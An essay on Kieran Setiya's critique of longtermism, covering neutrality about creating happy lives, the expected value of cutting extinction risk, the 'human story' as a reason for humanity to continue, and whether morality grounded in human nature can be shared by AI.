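Greediness sometimes helps the case for neutrality. Some philosophers have argued that if happy lives don't make the world better and miserable lives make it worse, extinction is desirable, since any long future will include some misery. Andreas Mogensen replies, in a manuscript listed on PhilArchive, that they misunderstand the kind of neutrality involved. If each happy life counted as exactly zero, one miserable life among trillions would be enough to make extinction better. If happy lives are instead incommensurable with their absence, they can cancel the badness of that one life just as they cancel gains.

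### Less greedy versions

According to Steele, Rabinowicz seems to favour a more moderate neutral range, and an upper limit on the range would restore Setiya's ranking. If the range stops at 10, the 8 trillion people at welfare 50 improve the world and peace is better than extinction. But each of them then adds at least 40 units, for a total of at least 320 trillion. The step from near-extinction to extinction is therefore again far larger than the step from peace to near-extinction, which is the longtermist conclusion Setiya set out to avoid.

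Steele has since turned her talk into a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). A student's response to it, *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, reports that the chapter contrasts an unlimited neutral range with a moderate one whose upper limit is not far above zero. The student objects that we couldn't apply the moderate version without knowing how well people in the distant future will live. The objection is fair if their lives will be close to the limit, but a rough guess would be enough if their lives will be far above it.

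Johann Frick and Nebel start instead from our reasons to benefit people, which they think depend on there being people to benefit. Everyone alive today gives us a strong reason to choose peace over extinction, and the people who come later would have good lives, so there is no misery to count against it. We should therefore choose peace, even if the outcomes are incommensurable in value. This fits Setiya's claim that we should care about "making the lives of those who will exist better". But it also brings back the problem of Chappell's party. The guests give us a reason to hold it, and people who will never exist give us no reason to refuse. Parity allowed Setiya to say that the party was no better than the future. If our reasons come only from people who will exist whatever we do, it seems that we ought to hold the party, unless the guests care enough about having successors.

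Steele leaves open whether some version of neutrality can be defended, but she thinks critics of longtermism would do better to challenge its empirical assumptions. David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, has done so. His series of blog posts on academic reviews of MacAskill's book begins with Setiya's review and its population ethics. Thorstad is sympathetic to the total view, but he still doubts longtermism and thinks effective altruists have exaggerated the risk of extinction.

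## If Setiya is right, how much should we worry about extinction and AI?

Neutrality removes one reason to prevent extinction, the value of the happy lives that would never begin. The deaths of 8 billion people are still a reason to prevent it, and Setiya takes them seriously. In the passage that Belshaw reprints, Setiya contrasts MacAskill's calm with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic measure of how close we are to destroying ourselves. In 2022 it stood at 100 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been.

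### Counting only people alive today

If we count only people now alive, saving a million of them is better than cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million. But a cut of one in 8,000 would save just as many people in expectation, and a larger cut would save more, so reducing the risk can be the better option even if we don't count future generations.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Lives saved, counting 8 billion people | Lives saved, counting 8 trillion |
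|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 80 billion |

These figures are only an illustration, but some longtermists think the risk is far above one in 8,000. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. This includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction, and many people think the figure is much too high. But even if the chance of extinction from AI is only a tenth of Ord's figure, or one percent, removing that risk would save 80 million people in expectation.

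In *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, a review of a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Setiya (2023) scornfully groups longtermist philosophers with billionaires "who hype the risk of AI apocalypse". His population ethics doesn't show that the risk is hyped. If the risk is one in a hundred, it is a serious danger to people alive now, whatever we think about creating happy people. To show that it is much smaller, he would need the kind of empirical argument that Thorstad makes.

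Even a high risk justifies spending money only if someone can reduce it at a reasonable cost. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. To do as much for people alive today, $1 billion spent on preventing extinction would have to cut the risk by one in 40,000. If we also count 8 trillion future people, a cut of one in 40 million would be enough. Nobody can measure effects this small, and some work on AI safety could even raise the risk, for example by persuading people that the problem is solved. Someone who accepts neutrality therefore needs much better evidence that the spending works than someone who accepts the total view.

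The date of extinction matters less than one might expect. By 2100 most of today's 8 billion people will have died of other causes, but extinction then would still cut short the lives of billions born since, and Setiya thinks we should care about everyone who will exist.

Greedy neutrality complicates all these sums. If possible future lives can offset a million deaths, as Steele argues, then counting only the living shows which option is better for them but may not show which is better overall.

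### People who will exist anyway

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says that if neutrality were true, making the future good while civilisation lasts might seem much more important than making it long. Protecting civilisation would still be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today, and perhaps for the art and science that would otherwise be lost. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, takes a harsher view, calling neutrality a "severe challenge to longtermism" because if it is correct, we should be indifferent about whether happy future generations exist.

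Plant is right about the argument for preventing extinction. But neutrality weakens the case for trajectory change much less, where trajectory change means a lasting change in how well the future goes rather than in whether humanity survives. Suppose 8 trillion people will live whatever we do, and a permanent world dictatorship would lower their welfare from 50 to 25. Preventing it would be worth 200 trillion units, so a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is worth 200 million. That is four times the value of saving a million people today who each have 50 units of welfare still to come, which is worth 50 million. This calculation doesn't require that creating happy people is good.

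So even if Setiya is right about neutrality, the arithmetic he complains about can still apply. He could reply that the dictatorship would change how many people are born, so greedy neutrality might cancel the gain. He could also deny that anyone today can know of an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of improving life for the next million years. The second reply seems better to me, but it is an objection to the longtermist's factual claims.

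MacAskill thinks AI could make a change last that long. He worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values gains permanent control of the future, perhaps with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he hopes the values guiding the future will be open-minded and "morally exploratory", but thinks it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in. He argues that if everyone knew nobody could entrench their own values, people would feel less pressure to build AGI first, and so less temptation to skimp on precautions. Someone who accepts neutrality can agree with all of this.

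MacAskill has since put more weight on this side of his case. *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay series, separates the chance that we survive from how good the future will be if we do. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and a surviving civilisation would achieve a tenth of its possible value, the expected value of the future is 8 percent of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10 percent, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. The priority MacAskill reaches is close to the one he thinks would follow from neutrality about happy lives, though he has not become neutral himself.

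### The human story

In his December 2022 talk, which Long Now Boston summarises, Setiya offered a different reason to care about extinction. He suggested that the size of the population doesn't matter in itself, and that we should care instead about "the continuation of the human story". That partly means preserving what we have, but survival alone is not enough, because "we have unfinished business". He pointed out that the world is still unjust, that there is a great deal we don't know, and that we have yet to make full use of our creativity or our ability to love.

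The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had a similar thought in 1978. He denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", since it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were unfinished. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference that other people need not share. Setiya needs more than a personal preference if he wants to argue that everyone ought to care whether humanity's story continues.

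Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, looks to the lives of people who already exist for a reason to worry about extinction. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* describes his infertility scenario, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early in this scenario, so it separates the end of humanity from the early deaths that would usually accompany it. Scheffler expects that many of our activities would stop mattering to us.

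Sinclair (2020), in *Why should we care if humans die out?*, explains why people can have a stake in humanity's survival even if they will never meet their successors. A medical researcher may be working towards a cure that will arrive only after her death, and people who write, worship or play sport often see themselves as continuing something that others will take up. Scheffler's argument therefore helps Setiya respond to Chappell's party example, because it gives the guests a reason of their own not to be the last generation. But that reason depends on their attachments, so a generation that cared only about the party wouldn't have it.

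Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn Bennett's preference into a reason that doesn't depend on such attachments. He distinguishes projects we can only continue, like art, from projects with a goal we can approach, like science, whose goal is a systematic understanding of nature. Scheffler's view mostly supports preserving what people already value. Knutzen thinks progress also matters, and compares science to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they don't live to see. He argues that such progress would be meaningful even if it made nobody better off.

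Setiya's list of unfinished business only partly fits this account. Our ignorance fits well, but Knutzen denies that injustice is a reason to keep humanity going. He argues that we ought to make institutions just if people are going to live under them, but that this doesn't settle whether there should be any people. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching a space probe, but only the probe's discoveries could be a reason to keep humanity going.

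*Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny 2025) is more favourable to Setiya's list. Masny starts from Susan Wolf's theory that a person's life gains meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects. Wolf's first examples are Mother Teresa, Einstein and Cézanne, and Masny infers that humanity's collective projects should likewise include artistic projects and moral ones, such as the abolition of slavery. Parfit had earlier described a view on which extinction would be terrible because it would prevent further achievements in science, art and progress towards a just world. A just world that people had built together could be an achievement worth waiting for, though it would be odd to keep humanity going merely so that it had injustices to correct.

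Masny's argument also creates a difficulty for Setiya. If people had never begun any worthwhile collective project, Knutzen's reason to prevent extinction wouldn't apply. Masny thinks they would still have a reason to survive and begin one, just as a person with an empty life has a reason to fill it. He adds that billions of people completing science in fifty years would be as meaningful as the same number completing it over five thousand. Extinction then looks bad because of the meaning it would prevent, much as the total view says it is bad because of the happiness it would prevent. If more meaning is always better, a bigger future may be better too. Setiya could avoid this conclusion by following Wolf, who thinks we should want enough meaning in our lives without trying to maximise it. But Setiya would then have to say how much is enough for a species.

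### Weighing the story against lives

Knutzen leaves open how to weigh a more meaningful future against people's welfare. Setiya's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction suggests a limit. Going from peace to near-extinction involves 7.92 billion deaths, while going from there to extinction involves another 80 million and the end of human history. If the first step is worse, as Setiya says many people would judge, then ending human history must be less bad than 7.84 billion deaths.

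On that assumption, extinction is at most about twice as bad as its death toll alone. Cutting the risk of extinction by about one in 16,000, rather than one in 8,000, would then be worth as much as saving a million people. For a one-in-a-million cut to be worth that much, the human story would have to be worth nearly a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. Setiya can therefore count the human story as an additional reason to prevent extinction without making tiny probabilities decisive.

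It may also restore the judgment that peace is better than extinction. Steele's argument against that judgment relied on a third history that differed from extinction only in its additional happy people. If those people would continue the human story, adding them could make the world better for a reason other than their happiness.

Setiya might refuse to measure the human story in lives. In his review of Nagel, he explains Kant's distinction between things with a price, which can be replaced without loss by something of equal value, and things with dignity, which cannot. But a government that funds both hospitals and pandemic prevention has to decide how much to spend on each, even if it never states a rate of exchange. Setiya concedes in the same review that it is hard to think about the distant future in a way that is "coherent, systematic, and morally sane", and says that we need new moral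 concepts but don't yet know what they are. The human story might be one of them, but he has only sketched it so far.

### "Our common humanity"

Setiya's remark about AI in *The New Moral Mathematics* concerns the nature of morality. In the passage that City Journal quotes, he says that morality isn't made by us, because we can't simply decide what the moral truth is, but that it is made for us and "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share."

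Setiya defended a related idea in *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012). Our moral beliefs count as knowledge only if it isn't luck that they are true. He argued that we can rule out luck if the moral facts depend partly on human nature, since the same nature that leads us to our beliefs would then help explain why they are true. An AI system without that nature would lack this route to moral knowledge, however intelligent it was.

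Setiya's review of Nagel suggests the same conclusion. Some critics of moral rights argue that our horror at killing one person to save two is only a mental shortcut, which we should correct by calculation. Setiya agrees with Nagel that nothing outside morality can show this, because in the end "all we have" are our reflective moral judgments. If these human judgments are the only test of a moral theory, an AI system can't overrule them just by calculating better.

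Such a system might still be a good adviser. A colour-blind person can learn which traffic light is red from what other people call it, and a model trained on human writing could similarly learn to predict what thoughtful people would conclude. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, asks whether that would be enough. Discussing the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude, the writer argues that Claude needs at least some of the abilities that empathy requires if it is to settle uncertain cases by imagining what Anthropic would do. Prediction is also least useful where thoughtful people disagree or have not formed a view, as in much of population ethics.

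The remark has less obvious consequences for AI successors. MacAskill considers the possibility of an AI we create replacing us. On the total view, that need not be a loss if the successors are conscious and happy enough. Setiya can object to the deaths of the people they replace, but if humans died out peacefully, he could not object, given neutrality, to the absence of more humans. He would have to ask whether the successors could continue the human story.

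AI systems could perhaps complete science, and on Knutzen's view that would remove one reason for humanity to continue, because the project would be finished. But they could not realise our capacity for love on our behalf. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that a definition of humanity should tell us when it has gone extinct and also reflect what we value about it. If we mean only the collection of living human beings, humanity would be extinct in a world of AI successors, though that world might still contain some of what we valued.

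The remark is also compatible with AI systems having moral claims on us. A morality that rests on human nature can require us to be kind to animals, which don't share that nature either. If an AI system could suffer, Setiya could consistently think that we ought not to make it suffer.

Other philosophers reject the idea that morality is made for us. On their view, as the City Journal reviewer describes it, moral facts exist prior to human beings and are part of the structure of the universe, like atoms and space. Torture seems wrong because of what it does to the victim, and it is hard to believe that it would have been acceptable if human nature had been crueller. Setiya could answer that we judge such crueller people by our own morality, which condemns them. But they could condemn us by theirs, so he would have to explain why ours is correct.

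If moral truth doesn't depend on human nature, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover it before we do, but it might not care about it. If Setiya is right, intelligence alone won't lead an AI to human morality. Either way, we can't rely on an AI to become good as it becomes more intelligent, and the danger to people alive today doesn't depend on which view is correct.
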